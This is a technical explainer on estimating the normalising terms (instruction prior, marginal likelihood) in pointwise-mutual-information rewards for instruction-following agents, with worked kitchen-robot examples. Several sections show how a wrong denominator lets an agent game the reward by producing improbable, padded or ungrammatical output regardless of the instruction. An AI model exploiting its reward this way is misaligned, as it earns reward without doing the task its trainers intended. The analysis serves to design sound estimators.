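# Estimating the instruction prior and marginal likelihood for pointwise-mutual-information rewards

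## The reward and the term that has to be estimated

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. For an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, a programmer would have to write a separate check for every instruction. A second model, usually a language model, can do the scoring instead. After the agent acts on an instruction, the second model computes how probable that instruction is, given the record of what happened. The reward is high when the agent's behaviour points clearly to the instruction.

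*FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) implements a very simple form of this. A vision model turns camera frames into vectors, a small adapter network maps these to inputs that a language model accepts, and the language model computes the log-probability of the instruction, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). That log-probability is the entire reward. If the user asks for a cup, the reward should be lower when the agent picks up a plate than when it picks up the cup.

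Instructions differ in their prior probability, so a short, common request can score well after almost any behaviour, while a long or odd one can score badly even after perfect obedience. A pointwise-mutual-information reward corrects for this by measuring how far the behaviour raised the instruction's probability above its prior. That prior must be estimated because no model supplies it directly.

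### Two forms of one quantity

Write g for the instruction and τ for the trajectory, the full record of observations and actions in one episode. The instruction prior p(g) is the probability of the instruction before anyone sees a trajectory. The likelihood p(τ|g) is the probability that the agent produces this trajectory when it receives g. Averaging the likelihood over all instructions, weighted by their priors, gives the marginal likelihood:

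p(τ) = Σ p(g′) p(τ|g′), summed over every instruction g′

The posterior p(g|τ) is the probability of the instruction once the trajectory is known, and Bayes' rule ties the four together: p(g|τ) = p(τ|g) p(g) / p(τ). Divide both sides by p(g), take logarithms, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) appears in two forms:

PMI(g; τ) = log [p(g|τ) / p(g)] = log [p(τ|g) / p(τ)]

The left-hand form gives the instruction-side reward, which scores the instruction given the trajectory, and the right-hand form gives the trajectory-side reward, which scores the trajectory given the instruction. The normalising term is the denominator, either p(g) or p(τ). PMI is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A value of zero means that the trajectory leaves the probability of the instruction unchanged, and a negative value means that the trajectory makes the instruction less likely. The average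 PMI over instructions and trajectories drawn together is the mutual information, which describes the whole system rather than any one episode.

Suppose a kitchen robot receives only three instructions: clear the table, wash the dishes, descale the kettle. In one episode it carries the kettle to the sink and fills it with water.

| Instruction | Prior | Likelihood of the trajectory | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | PMI (nats) |
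|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.24 | −1.08 |
| Wash the dishes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Descale the kettle | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 1.91 |

The products add up to p(τ) = 0.059. Under the posterior, the most likely instruction is to wash the dishes. PMI ranks descaling first, because the trajectory is 6.8 times as probable under that instruction as it is on average (log 6.8 ≈ 1.91). The posterior is the right quantity for guessing what the robot was told. PMI is better suited to a reward, because the trainer already knows the instruction and wants to know how much the behaviour had to do with it.

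The correction can be large. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) compute PMI from human annotations for two pairs with almost the same conditional probability. In a word-association experiment, 94% of people who saw SHOVE answered PUSH. In a data set of sentence pairs, 92% of annotators labelled one pair a contradiction. But PUSH makes up only 0.05% of all answers, while "contradiction" makes up about 20% of the labels, so the PMIs are 7.54 and 1.53 nats. Nearly all of the six-nat gap comes from the normalising term. Woodrow and Piech also stress that this term depends on the data set. For PUSH, it is how often people give that answer in the experiment, not how common the word is in English. Likewise, for an agent, p(g) is the frequency of the instruction among the tasks it receives, which may have little to do with how natural the sentence sounds.

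The two forms are equal when all four probabilities come from the same joint distribution of instructions and trajectories. In practice, a language model may supply p(g|τ) while the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) supplies p(τ|g), and the two need not be consistent.

### When the normalising term changes what the agent learns

For a fixed instruction, log p(g) is a constant. Whether a trainer can ignore it depends on what gets compared with what.

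Much current training of language models compares outputs for the same prompt. Group-relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of outputs for each question (64 in that work), scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that output. To save memory, the method uses the group mean in place of a second large network that would predict the expected reward. If all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero by convention, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) states.

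Subtracting log p(g) from every reward in such a group shifts the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The advantages are therefore identical, so the prior drops out on the instruction side. The estimate of p(g) doesn't have to be good as long as the whole group shares one value, but separate random estimates for each trajectory would not cancel.

Leaving out the marginal likelihood, by contrast, can change which trajectory gets the higher reward. Suppose the kitchen robot has a second possible trajectory, in which it rolls up to the counter and stops. It does this often whatever the instruction. The likelihoods are 0.45, 0.44 and 0.50 in the order of the table, so p(τ) = 0.45. Now suppose we train on "descale the kettle" with one trajectory of each sort in the group. The log-posteriors are −1.08 for filling the kettle and −2.89 for stopping at the counter,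 and the PMIs are 1.91 and 0.11. Filling the kettle scores 1.81 nats higher either way. But if the trajectory-side reward leaves out log p(τ), filling the kettle scores log 0.40 = −0.92 and stopping scores log 0.50 = −0.69. Stopping now has the higher reward, so training would teach the robot to stop at the counter.

Training compares trajectories, each with its own p(τ), so log p(τ) never cancels in training. It would cancel only when ranking several instructions against one trajectory. Woodrow and Piech derive a related result for a model that has to pick the true item from a list of candidates. The log-probability of the correct pick equals the PMI minus a constant that depends on the input and the list. This constant doesn't affect the ranking of candidates within one list, but it makes scores from different lists or inputs incomparable.

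*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely differ. A group of trajectories with PMIs a few hundredths of a nat apart therefore gets advantages as large as a group whose PMIs span two nats. Subtracting the mean cancels only a term that is exactly constant within the group, so any small quantity that varies within it gets magnified along with the signal. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

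Even without groups, adding a constant to the reward once per episode does not change the expected update in standard policy-gradient training, where the reward scales how strongly the update changes the probability of the actions taken. The constant only adds noise. The prior matters when a trainer ranks or filters trajectories across instructions. Since a posterior cannot exceed 1, PMI cannot exceed −log p(g), which for the kitchen robot means at most 0.36 nats for clearing the table, 1.39 for the dishes and 3.00 for the kettle. A filter that keeps only trajectories above 1 nat would discard every episode of table-clearing, including flawless ones. A cut-off of 0.5 on the posterior would be too lenient, because it would accept a trajectory that lowers the probability of "clear the table" from 0.70 to 0.60.

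*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) uses a threshold of this kind to train agents that follow instructions in games. A vision-language model scores how well the agent's recent play matches an instruction. When the score passes a calibrated threshold, the agent earns a one-off reward of 1 minus the frequency with which that instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of play, with a floor at zero. If "climbing the ladder" passes on 60% of steps, whatever the agent is doing, the reward is 0.4. An instruction that passes on 2% of steps earns 0.98. Subtracting the frequency is a linear stand-in for the log-ratio. It also makes the prior depend on the agent's recent behaviour, so the prior has to be measured again as the agent learns.

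The constant also matters when the reward is given at every step. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent on numbered skills that play the part of instructions. A classifier predicts the skill z from the current state s, and the reward at each step is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the classifier's probability and the prior p is uniform and fixed. Because log q(z|s) can't be positive, each further step would lower the total reward if the prior term were dropped, and an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as it could. With 20 skills, −log p(z) adds 3.00 nats per step. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 50%, the reward per step is 2.30 with the term and −0.69 without it, or +230 and −69 over a hundred steps. Comparing episodes within a group doesn't fix this, because the constant is added once per step and the episodes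 differ in length. Eysenbach and colleagues do allow dropping the term in tasks where the aim is to finish quickly.

A stepwise reward can avoid the repeated payment. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, take recorded tool-use trajectories, have a language model infer an instruction that fits each one, and then credit each action with the change it makes to the log-probability of that instruction:

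credit of action t = log p(g | steps up to t) − log p(g | steps before t)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the credits add up to the PMI of the whole trajectory. The prior term, log p(g), appears only in the first action's credit. To turn credits into training weights, Lyu and colleagues set negative credits to zero and rescale the rest so that the largest in each trajectory equals 2. Changing log p(g) therefore changes the first action's weight relative to all later ones.

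### How the environment drops out of the trajectory-side ratio

The trajectory-side form seems to ask for something hopeless. A trajectory's probability depends on the agent's choices and also on how the world responds, and nobody has a formula for how a web service or a kitchen responds. Written out, with sₜ for the state of the world at step t, aₜ for the action, hₜ for what the agent has seen so far and π for its policy:

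p(τ|g) = p(s₁) × ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ, g) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Collect the factors that belong to the world into W(τ) and the action probabilities into A(τ, g). Only A contains the instruction. Every term of the sum that makes up p(τ) then carries the same W(τ), which comes out in front and cancels:

PMI(g; τ) = log [ A(τ, g) / Σ p(g′) A(τ, g′) ]

If the kitchen tap works only half the time, all three likelihoods in the table halve and so does p(τ), so the PMIs don't change. For a language-model agent, A is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote. Tool replies belong to W. They stay in the context, but their probabilities don't need to be scored.

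Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this step to evaluate a new policy with data from another. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) derive it for an environment the agent observes fully. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (2013) makes the same split when part of the state is hidden. W can't be computed in that case, but it still cancels.

*When Does Action Credit Need Updating?* (2026) states that comparing two policies requires the environment to follow the same transition rules under both. For PMI, the corresponding condition is that the environment must respond in the same way whatever the instruction. This fails when tasks come with their own starting conditions. For example, if the kettle is full of limescale only when the instruction is to descale it, then p(s₁) depends on g, and the starting state reveals the instruction before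 the robot moves. The remedy is to condition everything on the starting state, including the prior, which becomes p(g|s₁).

The cancellation also requires scoring the actions. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, score only the next state s′ a skill produces. The probability of s′ is an integral over all the actions the agent might have taken, ∫ p(s′|s, a) π(a|s, z) da. The unknown dynamics p(s′|s, a) can't be factored out of this integral, so the method requires training a separate network to predict the next state.

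### Three ways to get the missing number

Without the dynamics, the trajectory side still requires a sum over every instruction the agent might have received, and natural language allows infinitely many. The instruction side requires p(g), the posterior averaged over all trajectories, but a language model only gives the probability of a text given a particular context.

Practitioners estimate the term in three ways. An unconditional score is the log-probability that a language model gives the text with nothing, or only a start token, before it. Lyu and colleagues estimate log p(g) this way. A content-free context is a neutral stand-in for the missing input, such as "N/A", a bare task phrase or a blank image, and the model scores the text that follows it. A sampled sum is computed by drawing K instructions or trajectories and averaging the resulting probabilities, as Sharma and colleagues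 do with skills drawn from their prior.

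## What a wrong normalising term does to the reward

An estimate of the normalising term can have a systematic error, which is hard to notice because repeating the calculation gives the same wrong number. The error's effect on the reward depends on whether it enters the numerator or the denominator of the ratio. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers, and any measured value appears with the name of the paper that reports it.

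### An error in p(τ) raises the average

Suppose a trainer uses some other distribution q(τ) in place of the marginal likelihood p(τ). The reward for one episode becomes

log [p(τ|g) / q(τ)] = PMI(g; τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ)

The shift depends only on the trajectory. If q underrates a trajectory by a factor of ten, that trajectory earns 2.30 nats too many under every instruction. If q overrates it by a factor of ten, it earns 2.30 too few. One might hope that these errors average out over many episodes, but they don't. Averaged over the trajectories the agent produces, the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q:

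KL(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log [p(τ) / q(τ)]

The KL divergence measures how badly q predicts samples from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so

average reward = mutual information + KL(p(τ)‖q(τ))

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) derive this identity in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* and note that researchers commonly minimise the left-hand side to limit how much information a representation carries. This is safe because the left-hand side is an upper bound on the mutual information. But training maximises a reward, and the left-hand side can rise while the mutual information stays the same. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with their skill-learning reward, which has the same kind of denominator. They write that for any approximation of that denominator, "the inequality goes the wrong way".

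The estimate q can be close to p on average and still be badly wrong for one trajectory. In the kitchen example, p(τ) is 0.059 for filling the kettle, 0.45 for stopping at the counter and 0.491 for everything else together. Suppose q gives filling the kettle only 0.0059 and spreads the missing 0.0531 proportionally over "everything else". The KL divergence is then only 0.085 nats, but filling the kettle scores 2.30 nats too high under every instruction. When the instruction is to clear the table, filling the kettle should score −1.08 and stopping at the counter 0. With q in the denominator, filling the kettle scores 1.22 and stopping still scores 0, so training would teach the robot to fill the kettle when asked to clear the table.

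### The agent can make the error larger

The identity holds for whatever policy the agent currently has, and training changes the policy. With q fixed, the average reward equals KL(p(τ|g)‖q(τ)) averaged over instructions. The policy that maximises this ignores the instruction and always produces the trajectory with the lowest probability under q, so its mutual information is zero. If that probability is e⁻⁵⁰, the agent earns 50 nats per episode. With the correct term, an agent that behaves in a completely distinct way for each of 1,000 equally likely instructions earns log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

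Real training starts from a sensible policy and may never get near this extreme, but the reward pushes the policy toward it from the first update, even if q starts out exact. An exact q becomes wrong as soon as the policy changes, unless the trainer recomputes it.

A version of this problem appeared in earlier work on chatbots. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) ranks candidate replies T to a message S by log p(T|S) − λ log p(T), which is PMI when λ = 1. The second term was meant to lower the scores of bland replies such as "I don't know", but it also lowered the scores of fluent ones, and the system tended to pick ungrammatical replies. In theory a λ below 1 should prevent this, because the first term should penalise bad grammar more than the second term rewards it. In practice the first term did not penalise some ungrammatical replies enough,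 mostly when the errors came late in long sentences. That system only selected among replies from a fixed model, whereas an agent trained on this score would also learn to produce more ungrammatical replies.

One response is to take both terms from a frozen reference model. A strange trajectory is then improbable in both the numerator and the denominator, so strangeness alone no longer raises the reward, though any disagreement between the reference model's two scores still affects it. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, take this approach partly because they expect that a reward computed from the changing policy could be raised by manipulating the policy's output probabilities without changing the underlying behaviour.

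### Errors on the instruction side pull in opposite directions

The instruction-side reward needs a posterior and a prior, and a language model may get both wrong. Write q(g|τ) for the estimated posterior and r(g) for the estimated prior. Adding and subtracting the true values gives

log [q(g|τ) / r(g)] = PMI(g; τ) + [log p(g) − log r(g)] − [log p(g|τ) − log q(g|τ)]

Each bracket averages to a KL divergence:

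average reward = mutual information + KL(p(g)‖r(g)) − average over τ of KL(p(g|τ)‖q(g|τ))

An error in the prior raises the average and an error in the posterior lowers it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, study an estimator with this structure, the difference between two entropy estimates that are each too high, and note that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Their main theorem says that a lower bound which holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can hardly exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats when computed from N samples. They still recommend the difference estimator because certifying a large mutual information takes an impractical number of samples, while the difference can be close to the true value even without a guarantee. Accuracy on average is little help for a reward, because two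 errors that cancel on average need not cancel for any particular trajectory.

Errors in the prior and the posterior also affect training differently. Suppose "descale the kettle" makes up 5% of the tasks, so that log p(g) = −3.0, but a language model gives the sentence a log-probability of −25. Using the language model's value makes the reward for every descaling episode 22 nats too high. This excess cancels when training compares episodes of the same instruction. An error in the posterior varies from trajectory to trajectory, so the agent can increase its reward by finding behaviour that makes q(g|τ) too high.

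But that gain is bounded, unlike the gain on the trajectory side. If the prior is exact, only the negative KL term remains, so no policy's average reward can exceed the mutual information. An agent that produces the same odd trajectory for every instruction gets an average reward of at most zero. A high average therefore requires behaviour that varies with the instruction, which is still a weaker condition than carrying the instruction out.

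When p(τ|g) comes from a model other than the policy that acted, the trajectory side also has a negative term. *CLUB* (2020) proves that the estimate is still too high on average as long as the KL error of the conditional distribution is no larger than that of the marginal.

### A score without an instruction is not an average over instructions

The cheapest candidate for q(τ) is the unconditional score: delete the instruction from the prompt and score the trajectory again with the same model. The hope is that

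p(τ with no instruction) = Σ p(g′) p(τ|g′)

Nam and colleagues state an equality of this form for the user descriptions they add to prompts. They use it to argue that a response generated for a randomly chosen description is an unbiased sample of the responses the model would give without a description. The equality is an assumption when applied to a language model, although for a probability distribution over users and responses it is the law of total probability.

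The two sides of the equation can differ even though any next-token model, including an untrained one, is consistent with itself. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) counts the free probabilities that such a model supplies for texts of a given length, and finds exactly as many as it takes to specify one joint distribution over those texts. Under that distribution, the left-hand side is the probability that a text begins with the trajectory. The right-hand side is the probability that the trajectory follows an instruction, with instructions weighted by how often the agent receives them. Self-consistency requires the probability of a second passage to equal the average of its probabilities after every possible first passage, weighted by the model's probabilities for those first passages. It doesn't require a passage to be as likely in second position as it is at the start of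 a text, and ordinary next-token training adds no term that would.

The error from a wrong normalising term can easily be larger than the PMI being measured. Suppose a reference model gives the phrase "Sure, I'll do that now" a probability of 0.2 after any instruction and 0.0001 at the start of a text. Its PMI is zero because it is equally likely after every instruction. But if the denominator is the probability at the start of a text, the phrase gets a reward of log 2000 = 7.6 nats, more than the 6.9 available for singling out one instruction among 1,000. Any text that is common in replies but rare as an opening is over-rewarded in the same way.

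In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to answer multiple-choice questions. They found that the models' estimates of an answer's probability with no question before it "vary wildly". They attribute this to training, which did not require the models to estimate unconditional probabilities of excerpts, and to the rarity of many answers on public web pages.

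More recent evidence comes from probabilities that models state in words. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven language models short sets of records, such as a news source's track record, and asked for the probability of a claim. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of each hidden state (such as whether the source is careful or careless) and the probability of the claim given that state. He then compared the direct answer with the average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by the model's probabilities for the states. The mean gap ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. These are stated probabilities of single claims, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to log-probabilities of long texts, but two of the patterns are still relevant.

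Where the inconsistency persisted across rewordings, most of it was specific to the item. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its weighted averages and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower, but these tendencies were small compared with the variation between items. A trainer could not remove such errors by subtracting one constant per model. The weighted average was also not always more accurate than the direct answer. On items with a gap above 0.5, it was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average had a mean error of 1.41, against 0.89 for the direct answer.

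Potash designed the test around a proposal by the non-profit LawZero to build a predictor whose training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among hidden explanations, so that direct answers and averages agree. The models he tested were not trained this way.

### A mixture of the same scores

The alternative is to compute the average explicitly. Score the trajectory under each possible instruction with one model, then add up the results:

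m(τ) = Σ p(g′) s(τ|g′)

Here s(τ|g) is the same score as in the numerator of the reward. The ratio s(τ|g) / m(τ) is consistent because its numerator and denominator come from the same joint distribution, p(g) s(τ|g).

When m(τ) is the mixture, s(τ|g) / m(τ) equals s(g|τ) / p(g) by Bayes' rule, where s(g|τ) is the posterior implied by the scores. The mixture therefore turns a trajectory-side reward into an instruction-side reward with an exact prior. The positive KL term disappears, leaving only the negative one. As a result, the average reward cannot exceed the mutual information between the instructions and what the agent actually does, even if the scoring model describes the agent poorly.

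The exploits above also stop working. If the odd trajectory has a score of e⁻⁵⁰ under every instruction, the mixture is also e⁻⁵⁰ and the reward is zero. "Sure, I'll do that now" has a mixture probability of 0.2 and also gets zero reward. If the model's probability for a trajectory is wrong by the same factor under every instruction, that factor cancels.

The mixture also holds each single reward to the PMI's own ceiling of −log p(g), because m(τ) contains the term p(g) s(τ|g) and can't be smaller than it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the same inequality for prediction: a weighted mixture of models loses at most log(1/w) nats against its best member, where w is that member's weight. An unconditional score enforces no such limit. (When K equally weighted samples that include the given instruction stand in for the full sum, the limit becomes log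 K.)

A mixture can give the wrong normalising term if its weights are wrong, for example when a trainer who doesn't know how often each instruction occurs weights them all equally. For the kitchen robot, equal weights give m = 0.173 for filling the kettle instead of 0.059, and the reward for filling it on the instruction to descale drops from 1.91 to 0.84 nats. This error is substantial but bounded, because the ratio p(τ) / m(τ) always lies between the smallest and largest ratios of true weight to assumed weight, here 0.05 / 0.33 = 0.15 and 0.70 / 0.33 = 2.1. The reward can therefore fall by at most 1.90 nats or rise by at most 0.74, whether the trajectory has ten tokens or 20,000. Leaving an instruction out of the sum is worse, because its assumed weight is then zero and the reward can be too high by any amount.

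### Small errors per token add up

Errors in a separately estimated q(τ) have no such bound. A language model's log-probability for a trajectory is a sum over tokens, so errors in the same direction add up. If q is too low by 0.01 nat per token, it gives each token about 99% of the probability it should. Over 20,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent that reasons and calls tools, this makes the reward 200 nats too high. A trajectory that fully identifies one of 1,000 equally likely instructions should have a reward of only 6.9 nats. To keep the total error below 1 nat, q would have to be accurate to 0.00005 nat per token.

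Dividing the reward by the number of tokens doesn't improve the ratio of signal to error, because it shrinks both by the same factor. The error falls back to 0.01 nat and the signal falls to 0.00035. Without the division, each extra token also adds 0.01 nat to the reward, so the agent is rewarded for padding.

A divergence of 0.01 nat is a very good match by the standards of language modelling. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares a language model with copies of itself whose weights are stored in 4 or 3 bits each, and reports KL divergences of 0.1 to 1 nat. Using such a copy as a frozen scorer saves memory, but if the numerator came from the full model and the denominator from a copy with a divergence of 0.1 nat, 20,000 tokens would add about 2,000 nats to the reward. Rounding the model's raw outputs from one 16-bit format (FP16) to another (BF16) before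 computing the divergence changed the reported values for 8-bit copies by 31 to 124%.

Reinforcement learning systems for language models usually generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two can score the same text differently even with identical weights. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difference to rounding in BF16, which keeps 7 bits for the fractional part of a number where FP16 keeps 10. *Relax* (2026) reports that for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the log-probabilities from generation and training differed in absolute value by 0.0122 in BF16 and by 0.0016 in FP16.

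These are absolute differences, and signed errors can cancel, so the total over 20,000 tokens isn't necessarily 0.0122 × 20,000 = 244 nats. If the signs were random and independent, the sum would typically be about 2 nats in BF16 and 0.3 in FP16. Two nats is still a large share of 6.9. Assuming independence may also understate the error for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that most tokens in such models differ very little between the two programs while a few differ enormously, in large part because the programs select different subnetworks. A few tokens could then account for most of a trajectory's error. A given shift in log-odds also changes the log-probability much more for an uncertain token than for one the model was nearly sure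 of.

A trainer introduces error into the reward by reusing the log-probabilities recorded during generation for the numerator and computing the denominator later with the training software. Scoring both with the same program, weights and number format removes that source of error.

The instruction side is less sensitive to per-token errors because the model there scores a sentence of perhaps twenty tokens. An error of 0.01 nat per token adds up to 0.2 nats. Judging 20,000 tokens of behaviour is still difficult, but that difficulty affects the quality of the posterior and doesn't add an error for each token of the trajectory.

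### Averaging over whole trajectories or at every token

A mixture can still give the wrong normalising term if the trainer averages over instructions at every token and then adds up the logarithms, instead of averaging the probabilities of whole sequences. Trainers may do this because language models supply probabilities token by token. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes its reward this way, although it defines the marginal likelihood over whole sequences. The two calculations can give very different results.

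Take two equally likely instructions. Under the first, each token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and under the second the probabilities are reversed. The agent receives the first instruction and writes ten A's. The average over whole sequences gives

log [0.9¹⁰ / (½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰)] = 0.69 nats

This is almost exactly log 2, the most that one can learn about a choice between two equally likely options. With a uniform average at every token, each A has a mixture probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and the total is

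10 × log (0.9 / 0.5) = 5.88 nats

The uniform token average is the correct marginal likelihood for an agent that receives a new random instruction before every token. Such an agent would produce ten A's in a row with a probability of about 0.001, whereas the actual agent, which keeps its instruction, does so with a probability of 0.174. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 5.18 nats, which is the whole excess in the reward. The excess grows without limit as the run of A's gets longer, and a thousand A's would receive a reward of 588 nats. The reward is also too high on average. Over all the sequences that the two instructions produce, the mean token-level reward is 3.68 nats, while the mutual information can't exceed 0.69.

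A correct calculation can also proceed token by token, provided that the weights change along the way. Start with w₁(g′) = p(g′). At token yₜ, compute

mₜ = Σ wₜ(g′) p(yₜ | g′, earlier tokens)

and then update every weight:

wₜ₊₁(g′) = wₜ(g′) p(yₜ | g′, earlier tokens) / mₜ

The weights are the posterior probabilities of the instructions given the text so far, and the product of all the mₜ is exactly m(τ). *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* states the same rule for mixtures of predictors. The rule applies to the example as follows.

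| Token | Weight of the given instruction before the token | Mixture probability of A | Reward for the token | Correct total | Total with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.093 | 0.681 | 1.176 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.011 | 0.692 | 1.763 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 2.351 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 5.878 |

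The first A is strong evidence for the first instruction and the fourth adds almost nothing, but uniform weights reward the same evidence ten times. With the correct weights, tokens receive almost no reward once the text has revealed the instruction, so a per-token reward offers little guidance for the rest of the trajectory. A trainer may therefore prefer uniform weights, whose signal lasts, but the sum is then no longer an estimate of the PMI.

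Sharma and colleagues faced the same choice with simulated robots. Each robot keeps one skill for a whole episode, so its current state is evidence about the skill, and the average over skills should use the probabilities given that state. They use the prior at every step instead. They call this crude, but sampling from the correct distribution could take too much computation, and they consider the prior a reasonable substitute for locomotion, where every skill should work from any state. They also tried drawing a new skill at every step, which makes the prior weights correct, but this badly hurt learning, and the resulting skills were neither useful nor interpretable.

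For a language-model agent with a fixed list of instructions, using the correct weights takes almost no extra computation. Both calculations need the probability of every token under every instruction, and the update adds only one multiplication and one division per instruction. Tool replies cancel here too and leave the weights unchanged. If there is a single reward at the end of the episode, the trainer can skip the recursion, sum the log-probabilities under each instruction and average the resulting sequence probabilities. Over thousands of tokens, these probabilities become too small for a computer to represent, so the trainer has to work in logarithms, subtracting the largest sum from every sum before exponentiating and adding it back at the end.

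## Sums over sampled instructions or trajectories: bias, variance and cost

The mixture m(τ) gives the right normalising term if the trainer can score the trajectory under every instruction. That is easy with three instructions, expensive with 10,000 and impossible with free text. A sampled sum keeps the form of the mixture but uses only K of its terms:

1. Draw K instructions g₁, …, g_K from the instruction prior.
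2. For each one, compute the score sᵢ = log p(τ|gᵢ), adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote.
3. Average the probabilities, working in logarithms: log p̂(τ) = s_max + log Σ exp(sᵢ − s_max) − log K, where s_max is the largest score.
4. Pay the agent log p(τ|g) − log p̂(τ).

Step 3 uses log-sum-exp, which long trajectories require anyway. Averaging the scores sᵢ instead can badly overestimate the reward. Suppose a tenth of the instructions fit the trajectory and the others make it e³⁰ times less likely. The correct reward for a fitting instruction is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, but averaging the scores gives about 27 nats.

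### Why the reward comes out too high

Divide each sampled likelihood by the true marginal likelihood:

wᵢ = p(τ|gᵢ) / p(τ) = p(gᵢ|τ) / p(gᵢ)

This ratio has a mean of 1 under the prior, because the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The mean of K such ratios, w̄ = p̂(τ) / p(τ), therefore also equals 1 on average, so p̂(τ) is an unbiased estimate of p(τ) for any K. But the reward contains its logarithm:

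estimated reward = PMI(g; τ) − log w̄

A logarithm falls faster below 1 than it rises above it. If w̄ is 0.5 the reward gains 0.69 nats, and if w̄ is 1.5 it loses only 0.41. So log w̄ is below zero on average, and the reward is too high. Expanding the logarithm around 1 shows by how much:

log w̄ ≈ (w̄ − 1) − (w̄ − 1)² / 2

The first term averages to zero. The average of (w̄ − 1)² is the variance of w̄, which is χ²/K, where

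χ² = E[(p(g′|τ) / p(g′))²] − 1, with g′ drawn from the prior

The reward is therefore too high by about χ²/(2K), and its variance is about χ²/K. The quantity χ² is zero when the trajectory gives no information about the instruction, and it grows as the posterior concentrates on fewer instructions.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely instructions, of which 10 fit the trajectory equally well and 90 don't fit at all. Then w is 10 for a tenth of the draws and 0 for the rest, so χ² = 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. With K = 64, the bias is 9/128 = 0.07 nats and the standard deviation is √(9/64) = 0.38 nats. The true PMI is 2.30 nats, so the estimate is usable.

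The average of log p̂ is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) used this bound to train generative models and showed that it never gets looser as K grows. Nowozin showed in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations* that its bias is of order 1/K. Domke and Sheldon proved in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) that K times the bias tends to χ²/2, provided that the ratio w has a finite moment slightly above the second and the average of 1/p̂(τ) stays finite as K grows.

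The example technically breaks the second condition. With probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 1 in 850, none of the 64 draws fits, so p̂(τ) is zero and the reward is infinite. In practice the reward would be very large instead, because a language model rarely gives a text exactly zero probability. Zero estimates do occur in *FlashHead* (2026), a method for speeding up the last layer of a language model. Its Monte Carlo check averages token probabilities over randomly drawn sets of tokens, and any token that appears in none of the sets gets a log-probability of minus infinity. This happened more often with fewer than 10,000 draws.

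### When one instruction in a thousand fits

If only one of 1,000 equally likely instructions fits the trajectory, and the other 999 make it e³⁰ times less likely, the true PMI is log 1000 = 6.91 nats and χ² is 999. A difference of 30 nats is small for a trajectory of 20,000 tokens, at 0.0015 nats per token.

At K = 64, the sample misses the fitting instruction in 94% of attempts (0.999⁶⁴), and the reward is then 30 nats. When the sample contains it once, the reward is log 64 = 4.16 nats. The mean reward is about 28 nats, so the bias is about 21 nats, much larger than the 7.8 the formula gives. The formula fails because it relies on w̄ staying near 1, and here w̄ is either almost 0 or at least 15.6.

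If a share f of the instructions fits equally well, χ² = 1/f − 1 and the PMI is −log f. So χ² = e^PMI − 1, and each additional nat of PMI multiplies the number of samples needed by 2.7. Keeping the bias near 0.1 nat requires K to be about 5χ², which is 45 draws in the first example and about 5,000 in the second. The list in the second example has only 1,000 entries, so scoring all of them would take less computation.

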